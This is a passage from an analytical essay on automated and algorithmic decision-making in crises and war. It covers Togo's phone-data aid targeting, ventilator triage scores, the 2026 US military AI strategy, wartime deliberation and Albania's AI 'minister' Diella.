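Aiken and colleagues report 4 to 21 per cent fewer wrongful exclusions than under geographic methods. The 21 per cent comes from the rural programme, where wrongful exclusions fell from 67 to 53 of every 100 people who should have been reached, so 14 more were reached. The 4 per cent comes from the imaginary national programme, where they fell from 52 to 50. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of this kind of research, attributes the whole range to the rural programme, but the improvement there was 13 to 21 per cent.

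A complete register of households would have done better. In the national simulation, the phone method wrongly excluded 9 to 35 per cent more people than the three register methods did. But Togo had no such register and no time to build one in a pandemic, and the best register figure, 37, assumes a perfectly calibrated formula, which rarely stays that way for long in practice. A simple national rule of paying farm workers, which any farmer could check, would also have missed slightly fewer poor people than the machine learning.

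The table measures only how well each method reached the poorest people, and by that measure the first phase's rule did worse than choosing recipients at random. But the government had chosen informal workers because they had lost their income, and the rule may have served that aim quite well.

The 53 per cent figure also calls for caution, because the rural survey did not measure consumption. The researchers instead estimated poverty from 12 facts about each household, which in national data explained just under half of the variation in consumption. The program had learned to predict this same estimate, so the rural result shows how well it reproduced the estimate, which may differ from how well it identified poor people. In the national simulation, which used measured consumption, the program's advantage over targeting by geography was smaller.

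The score also becomes less accurate as the phone data or the model ages. When either was about 18 months old, the share of correct selections fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the score's advantage over selecting people by geography. The model would probably become outdated faster in a war, since people who flee their homes call from different places and often call different people.

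### The people the score never saw

All the figures in the table describe people who already used a phone. In the 2018–2019 household survey, only half of rural people owned one (71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women). Several people could register on one phone if each had a SIM card, which must have helped, but those without a phone still had to borrow one.

Registration lost many more. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register. Of all those who tried, 72 per cent succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Suppose the poor were as likely as anyone else to try and to succeed. Then out of 100 poor voters, 40 tried, 29 got through, and the score picked out about 14. A perfect score would have picked all 29 and left the other 71 exactly where they were. (The true losses overlap in ways this sum ignores, so 14 is only a rough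 figure.)

The researchers found that the score did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But rural women without phones were never scored. An audit that covers only the people in the data can therefore miss that a programme has already excluded many of the people it was meant to help.

Surveys are the obvious way to find those people. The World Bank announced plans for several in 2021, to look for bias against groups such as women and people who cannot read. Aiken and colleagues had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 but postponed it indefinitely when COVID-19 returned. *Poverty Mapping* describes a similar study in Afghanistan, where phone data worked better when combined with survey answers. Households without phones were again the main worry.

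Machine learning played a smaller part in Novissi than the programme's size suggests. Cheney (2023), in *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives*, reports that Togo had by then distributed $34 million to 920,000 people, a quarter of its adults. But in April 2021 the World Bank put the rural phase, which used machine learning, at 57,000 people, a tenth of the number paid in the first phase.

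### Vaccines and hospital money

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine's first allocation of COVID-19 vaccine was about 5,000 doses. It ranked its staff with a formula based on age, job, infection rates among staff in similar jobs and departments, and state guidelines. The first list included some senior staff who rarely saw patients in person, but only seven of the more than 1,300 residents, the junior doctors who do much of the bedside work. Residents protested in the hospital, and its leaders apologised, blamed the algorithm and changed the plan.

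The algorithm was a sum that a person could do on paper. Residents scored low partly because they were young, and partly because they rotate between departments and so had no fixed location to enter in the formula. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff get a hundredth of a point for each year of age and up to one point for infections in their department. An administrator aged 64 in a quiet office scores 0.64 for age plus 0.2 for infections, or 0.84. A resident aged 29 on a COVID-19 ward should score 0.29 plus 0.8, or 1.09. But if her department field is blank and the spreadsheet treats a blank as zero, she scores 0.29 and ranks below the administrator.

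In spring 2020, the US government based its first large emergency payments to hospitals on their past revenue, which it could look up immediately. Pragya Kakani and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that year that, among counties that had received similar amounts, those with a disproportionately large Black population had more COVID-19, more of the illnesses that make it dangerous, and hospitals in worse financial shape.

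Revenue is a poor measure of need because it depends on prices as well as the number of patients. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients a year. The first receives $20,000 per patient and the second, whose patients have worse insurance, receives $10,000. A payment of 2 per cent of revenue gives the first hospital $400,000 and the second $200,000. Revenue also falls when people stay away because they cannot afford care, even though they still need it.

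The formula can be defended because Congress meant the money partly to replace income that hospitals lost when they cancelled ordinary operations, and a hospital with twice the revenue could lose twice as much. The formula was also fast, but speed helped less when a hospital received too little, because one that starts the crisis with two weeks of cash cannot wait as long for more as one with a year's worth. Later rounds set money aside for hospitals with many COVID-19 patients and for those serving poorer people.

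### Who gets the ventilator

Hospitals also had to plan for a shortage of ventilators. Many American plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which doctors devised in the 1990s to describe how ill intensive-care patients were. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, up to a total of 24. The plans generally gave priority to patients with low scores, who seemed more likely to survive.

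Critics objected especially to the kidney points, which depend largely on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. A woman with long-standing kidney disease whose level is always 2.1 milligrams per decilitre has two points before she catches a new illness. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, partly because they have had worse medical care, so the score can count past disadvantage against them. In 2021, Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues tested SOFA on the records of past patients and found that it overestimated Black patients' risk of dying.

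Defenders of triage scores, including the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo, replied that hospitals should correct for such inequities and keep trying to save the most lives. The alternatives can also be unfair or cost lives. If hospitals treat whoever arrives first, they favour people who live nearby and have a car. A lottery can give the last ventilator to someone who will almost certainly die even with it, instead of someone it would have saved. A doctor who decides by instinct may be just as biased as the score, and leaves no written rule that others can test for bias.

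This is a good reply if the score predicts survival reasonably well. Robert Raschke and colleagues found in 2021 that, among COVID-19 patients who needed a ventilator, SOFA predicted survival only slightly better than chance and worse than age alone. That undermines the argument from lives saved more than the racial bias does, because SOFA would still be a weak predictor if the kidney points were corrected. Ranking patients by age would predict survival better, but many people would consider it unjust.

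### Repair money in Ukraine

Ukraine automates civilian aid more cautiously than drone supply. Its eVidnovlennia ("eRecovery") programme, which began in 2023, compensates people for war damage to their homes. An owner can apply through Diia, the government's app for public services, which draws on official property records. A commission set up by the local authority inspects the home, records the damage and decides on the claim. The state then pays money for repairs into a special account that the owner can use only for building materials and work.

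Software handles the application, the records and the payment, while people judge the damage. The inspection is slow, and a commission can't safely visit a street under shellfire, so some of the owners with the worst damage may wait longest. But an owner can dispute the decision on grounds that everyone understands. If the commission reports that her roof is intact, she can show that it isn't. A Togolese farmer whose phone use suggested that she was slightly too rich for aid had no comparable evidence to offer.

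### Can neighbours do better?

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook, summarises a chapter by Banerjee and colleagues on how self-organisation can outperform traditional crisis response. According to the summary, AI can help communities share what they know, coordinate volunteers and combine citizens' preferences when official responses fail, but badly designed AI can also entrench bias, surveillance and exclusion. The introduction gives no measurements, and "can outperform" is a modest claim because a single good example would support it.

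During Chile's 1972 strike, workers, students and neighbourhood groups set up their own networks to transport and distribute food, the sector where Edwards found no measurable benefit from government priority. Edwards measured what factories produced, while the networks got food to households, so the finding doesn't show whether the networks did better than the ministry. Testing that would require data on how much people ate in districts with strong local groups and in similar districts without them.

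Local groups are better placed to find people. A neighbour knows that the widow at the end of the road has no phone, which Togo's system could not detect. But local groups can share out only what they have, and they cannot tell from their own town that there is spare fuel 300 kilometres away. The telex network was useful because people on the spot reported what they lacked to someone in Santiago, who could send a truck.

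Such a connection also makes it easy for the centre to take over. Beer wanted Cyberstride to warn a factory first and give it time to solve the problem before anyone higher up heard. Shalizi's *Project Cybersyn* quotes Medina's finding that in practice the staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time. A government that wants local groups to keep some independence in a crisis therefore needs a rule about who hears what and when, and its officials have to follow that rule even when they are frightened.

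### What a hearing would have caught

If each authority had held a short hearing before using its rule, some of the affected people could have questioned an official who had to answer them. At Stanford, a resident would probably have asked which department to enter for someone who changes department every month. Counting the people on the list by job would also have exposed the problem. But the chief residents wrote that the hospital's leaders had found the error before releasing the list and decided not to correct it first. If they were right, a hearing would have helped only if someone there had the power to hold the list back.

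The director of a poor hospital would have told the US government that revenue doesn't measure need. She might still have lost the argument, because replacing lost income was a legitimate aim and officials wanted to pay quickly. A hearing could have produced a compromise, such as the government paying part of the money immediately based on revenue and reserving the rest to guarantee a minimum for hospitals with little cash.

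In Togo, villagers at a hearing would have raised the lack of phones within minutes. The organisers already knew about it but accepted it because phone payments avoided face-to-face contact during an epidemic. A hearing might have added pressure to act, such as by sending someone with a spare phone and a box of SIM cards. This would have taken little time compared with the months between the first payments in April and rural registration in November.

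Finding a formula's errors across many people requires data on what happened to them, and preferably a trial run on old records before anyone depends on the result. No villager could have told the government that the score would miss 53 per cent of the poorest phone users and a canton rule 67 per cent, and no patient could have noticed that SOFA overestimated the risk of death across thousands of others. Hearings are better for finding a missing group, a blank field or a doubtful aim.

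In April 2020 Massachusetts published guidelines for rationing intensive care. Doctors and disability advocates objected that the guidelines would count patients' existing illnesses and disabilities against them, and the state revised them within weeks, before any hospital had to use them. This came close to a hearing, though the state had not planned one. It helped that the objectors were organised and could read a technical document. People without phones in rural Togo would have been much harder to consult, and a text message inviting them to comment would not have reached them.

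## Is deliberation too slow for war?

Togo's government had months in which to hold a hearing, but a government at war may not. People often say that a government that stops to argue will lose to one that doesn't. This is true of some decisions, mainly those that soldiers must make within seconds for a purpose nobody disputes, but the argument is weaker for decisions about who gets fuel.

### The argument from speed

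The argument runs as follows:

1. War rewards the side that acts faster.
2. Deliberation costs time.
3. Machines decide faster than people.
4. Rivals will let machines decide.
5. So deliberation should give way to machines.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the time saved is worth more than whatever the deliberation would have contributed. Most of the real disagreement is about that assumption.

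The first premise comes mainly from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who developed his ideas in briefings from the 1970s onwards. Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. A pilot who completes the cycle faster changes the situation before his opponent has finished responding to it. Boyd extended the idea from dogfights to whole armies. But he gave most weight to orientation, the step of making sense of what has been observed, and a commander who misunderstands the situation only makes mistakes sooner by hurrying. The theory also concerns opponents who react to each other move by move. An enemy gains little if the besieged governor takes another hour to decide how hospitals rank against the army, provided the trucks keep running in the meantime.

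Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, made a constitutional case against relying on deliberation in an emergency. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). He meant that no law can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide whether one exists and what to do about it. He thought parliaments talked to avoid deciding. But his argument is hard to use in favor of automation, because he wanted a person to decide. In the same book, he complained that liberal thinkers pictured the state as a machine that runs by itself. Applying a formula to a case its author never foresaw is close to what he was attacking.

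The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a more careful case in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in emergencies because it knows more, can keep secrets and moves quickly. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does. Their argument supports shifting decisions from many people to a few who still have to face voters, but it gives much less support to shifting them to a program, which doesn't stand for election.

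The premise about rivals comes from military officials. A Chinese military journal speculated in 2016 that commanders would have to hand most battlefield decisions to machines, and American officials often describe AI as a race. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That is reasonable for a weapon that works. If an enemy's convoys arrive in ten hours, the governor does need convoys that arrive as fast, but she can have them without copying how the enemy's government decides what to put in them.

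### The American strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, made the argument official policy in its AI strategy of 9 January. In the six-page memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

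Hegseth doesn't say whether "alignment" means that AI systems act in line with people's aims or, as officials often use the word, that offices agree with each other. He doesn't estimate the risks in either case, so he is telling officials which mistakes to prefer. Elsewhere he tells them to approach risk trade-offs and "other subjective questions as if we were at war".

Most of the memorandum consists of orders with deadlines:

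| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Justify any refusal of a data request from the department's AI office | 7 days |
| Hand over up-to-date catalogues of data | 30 days |
| Name at least three more AI projects in each service, command and agency | 30 days |
| Make new commercial AI models available to the forces | 30 days after public release |
| Set tests of models' objectivity, as a main criterion for buying them | 90 days |
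| Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services | 180 days |
| Demonstrate each of seven leading projects to its users | Six months |

A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Hegseth also wants small teams to compete, with results that everyone can see. He puts this under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", which makes him a poor source to cite in favour of a central optimiser.

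In a speech the same month, Hegseth said the department would treat obstacles to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. These obstacles are mostly administrative clearances, and some should probably go. But testing is how a department learns that a system doesn't work, and a board that meets to remove barriers has an incentive to treat a failed test as a barrier.

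The strategy governs how one department adopts AI. It does not change Congress's powers, and it does not propose that software choose the country's aims or replace any part of the government.

### What the projects had delivered

By October 2026 officials had more to show for some of the seven projects than for others:

| Project | Aim | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for all staff | At least 1.7 million users |
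| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting with drones and AI | Trials, and a claim of fielded drone capabilities |
| Agent Network | AI agents that help plan and direct operations | Launched in June, with first targeting agents due within a year |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for agents in office work | Aims described |
| Ender's Foundry | Better combat simulations | Aims described |
| Open Arsenal | Turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Aims described |
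| Project Grant | Replace "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | Aims described |

GenAI.mil has spread fastest, although it opened in December 2025, a month before the strategy. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes a senior official who said on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. Graham's headline, published two days later, gives a figure of more than 2 million users in a single week. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the service, so either the officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong.

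Even adding new chatbots took a long time. In January Hegseth promised that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that the department announced its arrival on 31 August, along with ChatGPT. The addition of ChatGPT followed an agreement signed in 2025. A debate about aims probably did not cause Grok's delay, since Hegseth, who was in charge, had already decided to add it.

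Drone trials for Swarm Forge began in January, when troops in Florida flew four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks (Potomac Officers Club, *Agent Network*, 2026). The AI office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for a larger trial planned for June (Jamison, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, 2026). The strongest claim comes from the office's own website, which credits Swarm Forge with taking new drone capabilities from development to use by trained operators in 90 days (CDAO, *Organization*). That would be impressively quick, but the claim is about fielding equipment and gives no evidence of how the drones performed.

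The Pentagon's Agent Network comes closest to automating wartime decisions. In *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the trade journalist Jane Edwards (2026) describes software agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The agents only advise, because people keep the decisions about targets.

The other projects are harder to judge. In May an official still described Open Arsenal and Project Grant in the future tense, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Breaking Defense suggested that Open Arsenal might mean updating weapons' software quickly when an enemy fields new equipment, and called Project Grant the most mysteriously described of the seven.

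Hardly any of these figures show whether anyone made a better or faster decision. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and on its effect on missions. Use is far easier to count than effect, so an office that wants to keep its budget has a reason to log in often, much as Ukrainian crews had a reason to hunt whatever earned points.

### How long do parliaments take?

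Parliaments can legislate very quickly. On 24 August 1939, with war expected within days, the British Parliament took the Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill through every stage in both Houses, and it became law that evening. The act let ministers make regulations for defence and supply without a new act each time. On 22 May 1940, as German forces reached the Channel, Parliament passed a second act in one day that let the government require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal.

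Ukraine's parliament was quicker still. Russia invaded before dawn on 24 February 2022. President Zelensky decreed martial law from 5.30 that morning, and within hours 300 deputies had voted to approve it, although the constitution allows parliament two days. Soldiers did not have to wait for the vote, because the decree had already taken effect, but the deputies could still have rejected it.

These votes were fast partly because almost everyone agreed, and because the drafting was done. British officials had spent years before the war preparing emergency legislation. But an afternoon was too short to examine so large a grant of power properly. Some of that scrutiny came later, on 31 October 1939, when MPs objected so strongly to the new regulations, especially one on detention without trial, that the government agreed to rewrite them. The regulations remained in force while it did so.

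A fairer test of the speed argument is a case where legislators disagreed. President Biden asked Congress for about $60 billion for Ukraine in October 2023. The Senate passed a version in February 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote until 20 April. By then Ukrainian gunners had been rationing shells for months, and people probably died because of the delay.

Much of the delay, however, had little to do with the speed of deliberation. House leaders held the bill back for two months because many of their members opposed it. When they allowed a vote, it passed by 311 to 112. A firm deadline for a vote would have prevented most of that delay. A machine could have done so too, but only if someone had first given it the authority to decide whether Americans should pay for Ukraine's defence, which was the question in dispute.

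### Where the hours go

Most wartime decisions never reach a parliament, so parliamentary debate doesn't delay them. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Samuel Canter (2026) draws on his experience as a staff officer at the Pentagon and the White House. He divides staff work into five stages: receiving a requirement, assigning it, analysing the problem, producing a paper or briefing, and following it through. He thinks agencies could automate much of this, but warns that if they automate too much, staff will lose the habit of critical thinking and nobody will be clearly accountable. He adds that automating unevenly will leave fast offices waiting for slow ones.

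Scattered data and limited computing power can cause delays even when staff work quickly, and neither problem comes from too much discussion. Hegseth complained in his January speech that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate databases. Stanley said in September that the growing demand for computing power scared him because "we don't have the capacity".

In the siege, suppose a fuel convoy takes 48 hours from request to delivery:

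| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Cabinet decides the priorities | 2 |
| Staff plan the convoy | 8 |
| Ministries give clearance | 14 |
| Crews load and drive | 24 |

Abolishing the cabinet meeting would save 4 per cent of the time. Software that did the planning in minutes would save about 17 per cent, and halving the clearance would save 15 per cent. In general, even removing deliberation completely cannot save more than its share of the total time. In the American air planning cycle described earlier, commanders spend 12 of the 72 hours, or a sixth, on objectives.

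Even 4 per cent is too high, because no sensible cabinet meets about every convoy. If one two-hour meeting sets priorities for a fortnight, it covers 1,120 truckloads, with about six seconds of debate for each. The trucks can also follow the old priorities while ministers debate new ones. Deliberation delays supplies when each load has to wait for it, and ministers can avoid that delay by delegating execution while still debating the priorities.

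### Steel, landing craft and bombers

Deliberation can also make a plan work, as American war production shows. Early in the Second World War, officials gave each military order a priority rating, and factories had to fill the highest-rated orders first. This simple rule needed no meetings, but officers rated their own orders highly, and soon there were more top-rated orders than metal to fill them. If a mill has 100 tons of steel and top-rated orders for 130, it cannot use the ratings to decide which 30 tons to refuse. Officials added new grades above the top one, but those filled up too.

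The War Production Board replaced this with the Controlled Materials Plan, which Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, designed in 1942. It came fully into force in July 1943 and worked in three steps:

1. The Army, the Navy and other agencies, including one that spoke for civilians, said how much steel, copper and aluminium they needed each quarter.
2. A committee with members from those agencies compared the total with the expected supply and cut the requests until they fitted.
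3. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors, and they passed part of it to their suppliers.

An agency could no longer promise metal that didn't exist. The third step was largely bookkeeping, and a computer could do most of it today. In the second step, the agencies argued, and each had to defend its claim in front of rivals who would get whatever it lost. The plan replaced a rule that had stopped working, but it doesn't explain the whole American production boom, because output had already risen steeply in 1942.

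A related dispute shows that calculation and debate depend on each other. In 1942 Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, economists at the board, calculated that the military's plans for 1943 exceeded what the economy could produce. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply, replied that their work should be hidden "from the eyes of thoughtful men". After angry meetings in October, the military chiefs cut the programme from more than $90 billion to about $80 billion. The economists' figures were right, as far as anyone can tell, but they changed the plan only because people had to answer them at a meeting.

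Congress also contributed, in one case by pressing the Navy to move faster. In March 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman to investigate waste in the defence programme. The committee looked into boats for landing tanks on beaches. The Navy's Bureau of Ships preferred its own design to one by Andrew Higgins, a boatbuilder in New Orleans. In May 1942 the Navy tested both off Virginia, each carrying a tank. Higgins's boat handled the rough water, but the bureau's nearly sank. The committee then criticised the bureau for sticking with its own design for so long.

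People often credit the Truman Committee with saving $10 billion to $15 billion, but that figure is suspect for the same reason as DART's thirty-year payback. Truman kept the committee away from strategy because he had read about a congressional committee that pestered Lincoln's generals during the Civil War, and he did not want his own to do the same.

In Britain, the best-known wartime argument about numbers concerned the bombing of German cities. On 30 March 1942 Churchill's scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent him a short calculation. Cherwell estimated that factories would build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and that each would drop about 40 tons of bombs before it was lost. British experience suggested that a ton dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. If half the bombs hit the 58 largest German towns, where about 22 million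 people lived, those 200,000 tons would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless.

Lindemann multiplied correctly, but Henry Tizard, who also advised the government on science, and the physicist Patrick Blackett, who worked for the Admiralty, disputed the figures he started with. According to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961), Tizard thought the estimate was five times too high, Blackett thought it was six times too high, and a survey after the war put it at ten times too high. A little optimism at each step is enough to produce errors of that size. If factories build 7,000 bombers instead of 10,000, each drops 30 tons instead of 40, and a quarter of the bombs hit the towns instead of half, the tonnage hitting the towns falls from 200,000 to 52,500.

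The dispute was as much about how to use scarce aircraft as about arithmetic, because the same long-range aircraft could protect Atlantic convoys from submarines. Blackett later estimated that one such aircraft would save at least half a dozen merchant ships in its working life. He thought it might kill a couple of dozen people and destroy some houses if it bombed Berlin instead.

Tizard and Blackett lost the argument. The Air Ministry had already ordered attacks on cities in February, and Churchill kept to that policy, so the case is not a success for deliberation. Both critics were well informed and found the error within weeks, which is quick enough for a campaign lasting years, but they argued in private memoranda to people who had no duty to answer them. An optimiser using Lindemann's figures would have chosen the same targets.

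### Do democracies win their wars?

If deliberation were a serious handicap, states that deliberate should lose more often. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam tested a closely related claim in *Democracies at War* (2002), using wars from 1816 to 1987. Democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started, against 60 per cent for dictatorships. Among states that were attacked, democracies won 63 per cent and dictatorships 34 per cent.

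Reiter and Stam offer two main explanations for why democracies tend to win wars. The first is that elected leaders tend to start only wars they expect to win, because they fear losing office after a defeat and open debate gives them better information. The second is that democracies' soldiers fight with more initiative. In the first explanation, the advantage comes from deliberation before the war, which does not show that democracies decide faster or better once fighting begins. Reiter and Stam also find that the advantage fades as wars drag on.

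Michael Desch replied in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that most of these wars are poor tests. Some were so uneven that any government would have won. In others, such as the Second World War, democracies and dictatorships fought on the same side, so it is hard to say which system deserves the credit. Desch concludes that a state's form of government hardly matters compared with factors such as its power.

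Alexander Downes raised a more technical objection in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009). Reiter and Stam had left out draws and classed every state as an attacker or a target, including states that joined a war later. When Downes included draws and put the late joiners in a separate group, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also examined Lyndon Johnson's decision to escalate in Vietnam. Johnson doubted that he could win, but he feared that losing South Vietnam would wreck his domestic programme. Under Reiter and Stam's theory, democratic politics should have kept him out of the war, but it pushed him into it.

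The objections are too strong for anyone to claim that democracies win wars because they deliberate. But the figures also weaken the argument that deliberation is too slow for war, because even the sceptics found no sign that democracies do worse. Democracies differ from other states in much besides deliberation, including wealth and choice of allies, and no data set records how long cabinets spent deliberating.

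### Settling the rules beforehand

Political theorist Stephen Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) argues against the idea that emergencies call for fewer rules. Holmes points to hospital emergency rooms, where staff follow strict routines because they are hurried and frightened. Nurses check a patient's blood type against the label on the bag even when seconds seem to matter, because the wrong blood can kill the patient faster than the delay would. People under pressure make predictable mistakes, and a rule written under calm conditions can prevent some of them.

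Elaine Scarry makes a similar case in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011). She argues that people can do their thinking before an emergency and store the result as a habit. She is responding to leaders, who often imply when they declare an emergency that there is no time to think. Someone giving cardiopulmonary resuscitation can act at once because doctors have already argued at length about how many times to press on the chest. The rescuer follows their latest standard, which they changed in 2005 from 15 compressions for every two breaths to 30.

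Posner and Vermeule answer that emergencies differ, so rules written after one may not fit the next. This is a serious problem for rules that prescribe what to do, since a hospital plan for a flu epidemic may be useless in a siege. It is less of a problem for rules about who may decide, for how long, and what nobody may take away. Ukraine's constitution could give parliament two days to vote without anyone having predicted a Russian attack on Kyiv, and the governor's 25-load floor works whether the bridge is shelled or flooded. Such rules can still fail, not least because emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies.

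This reply also allows a role for machines. A program stores decisions made earlier, so it can do well at carrying out rules that people settled in advance, but Holmes and Scarry give no reason to let it rewrite those rules.

### When there are only seconds

Whether to keep a check can be put as a comparison. Suppose a check takes time *t*, has a probability *p* of catching a serious mistake, and that the mistake would do harm *L*. If waiting does harm *C*(*t*), the check is worth making when:

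*pL* > *C*(*t*)

The harm from waiting often stays near zero until a deadline and then jumps. If a hospital has oxygen for 36 hours and a convoy takes eight to reach it, the governor can spend several hours on the decision with almost no harm. After 28 hours, every minute of delay may lead to deaths.

A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 15 kilometres away will hit in 50 seconds. The crew has no time to deliberate, and if several missiles arrive together, they may be unable to choose targets by hand. Navies therefore have guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can track and fire at incoming missiles on their own once the crew has switched them to automatic mode. The speed argument holds here, where nobody on board disputes the aim, and it supports letting machines act within limits that people set before the missile appeared.

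Those limits still need care. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that the system ran largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust its software. That might have been sensible during an attack by dozens of missiles, but there were few Iraqi missiles and thousands of friendly flights, so *p* was higher and a few more seconds of checking would often have been worth the risk.

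Cyber defence is another plausible case, because an intruder's software can move through a network faster than a person can read the alerts. Even so, the US Army has been cautious. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said people still checked all the work of its AI agents. He intends to let agents do more on their own as they prove reliable at particular tasks.

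The case for automatic interception does not extend to automatic retaliation, although both begin with the same radar warning. If the warning is false, an interception usually wastes a missile, but a nuclear strike starts a war. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, though he later said he had not been sure.

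## Could an automated system choose a government's aims as well as its means?

A perfect early-warning system would have shown Petrov's superiors that no missiles were coming. If missiles had been coming, it could have shown where each would land, but not whether to kill millions of Americans in return. The governor's truck program has the same limit. It can forecast when the southern hospital will run out of oxygen and find the cheapest way to prevent that. Like any program, it could also output a number for the weight *w*, but better forecasts would not give the people whose supplies depend on that number the reason they would need to accept it.

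### What better results would justify

If AI predicts and plans better than any official, the case for letting it govern starts with consistency. A fixed program gives the same answer whenever it gets the same figures, while a tired minister may give the hospitals 28 loads on Monday and 22 on Thursday. Language models can vary from one run to the next, so this advantage depends on the software. A program also has no relatives in the haulage business to favour, and it can process every depot's stock report.

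The philosopher John Danaher takes these advantages seriously, although he is best known for arguing against algorithmic rule. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he notes that algorithms already predict better than human experts in some fields, and that an understaffed tax agency could use them to find patterns of evasion its inspectors would miss. He also discusses Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation can protect minorities by giving prejudiced officials less discretion. Danaher doesn't endorse this, because programmers can build their own prejudices into software, but he thinks careful design might reduce the problem.

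A tax agency knows what it is looking for, so people can tell whether the software finds more of it. Forecasts can be checked too. If the governor's program predicts that the hospital will run out of oxygen on Tuesday, she can check on Tuesday, and after 200 such forecasts she will know how far to trust it. But if the program counts an army load as worth 1.9 civilian loads, no later event will show whether that weight was right. If the army holds the town and 40 patients die, whether that is a success depends on the weight chosen.

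A defender of AI rule could answer that some aims really are better than others, and that a sufficiently capable AI might know which. That may be true, but people could test the AI only on easy moral questions where they already agree. On hard ones, they could only listen to its reasons and judge them, so they would still be deliberating, with the AI as a participant.

### Albania's minister

Albania has come closest to acting on the case from results, at least formally. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's e-Albania website. Prime Minister Edi Rama then made it "minister of state for artificial intelligence", in a cabinet that parliament approved on 18 September 2025, to intervene in public procurement. Yet it has no ministry, staff or budget, and nobody has been named as legally responsible for its decisions, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de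 IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be legally responsible for them.

Rama's argument is about corruption. He calls Albania a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody, and says that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals. He promised public tenders "100 per cent free of corruption". But Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* also quotes him as saying that Diella will only process data quickly and will not have the power to govern or take final decisions, which would make the minister an adviser.

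In September 2026 it was hard to establish that Diella was even advising on tenders. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role was unclear, and Reida Kashta, the head of the procurement agency, told the network's reporters that the project was "still in development". Officials had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. Rama's government has also presented a new centralised purchasing system that uses AI. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports Rama's assurance that technology will support every step while people keep making the decisions. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes Diella's visible part in the launch, which was a video message. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, calls Diella an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name.

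The AI minister Diella has the face of the actress Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to lend her image and voice to a website assistant, not a minister. Bisha is suing for €1 million. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case proceed, according to Τα Νέα's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

A worse problem is that prosecutors suspect managers at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. A court put the agency's director under house arrest. According to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, no court has convicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. There is also no sign that anyone used Diella to commit fraud.

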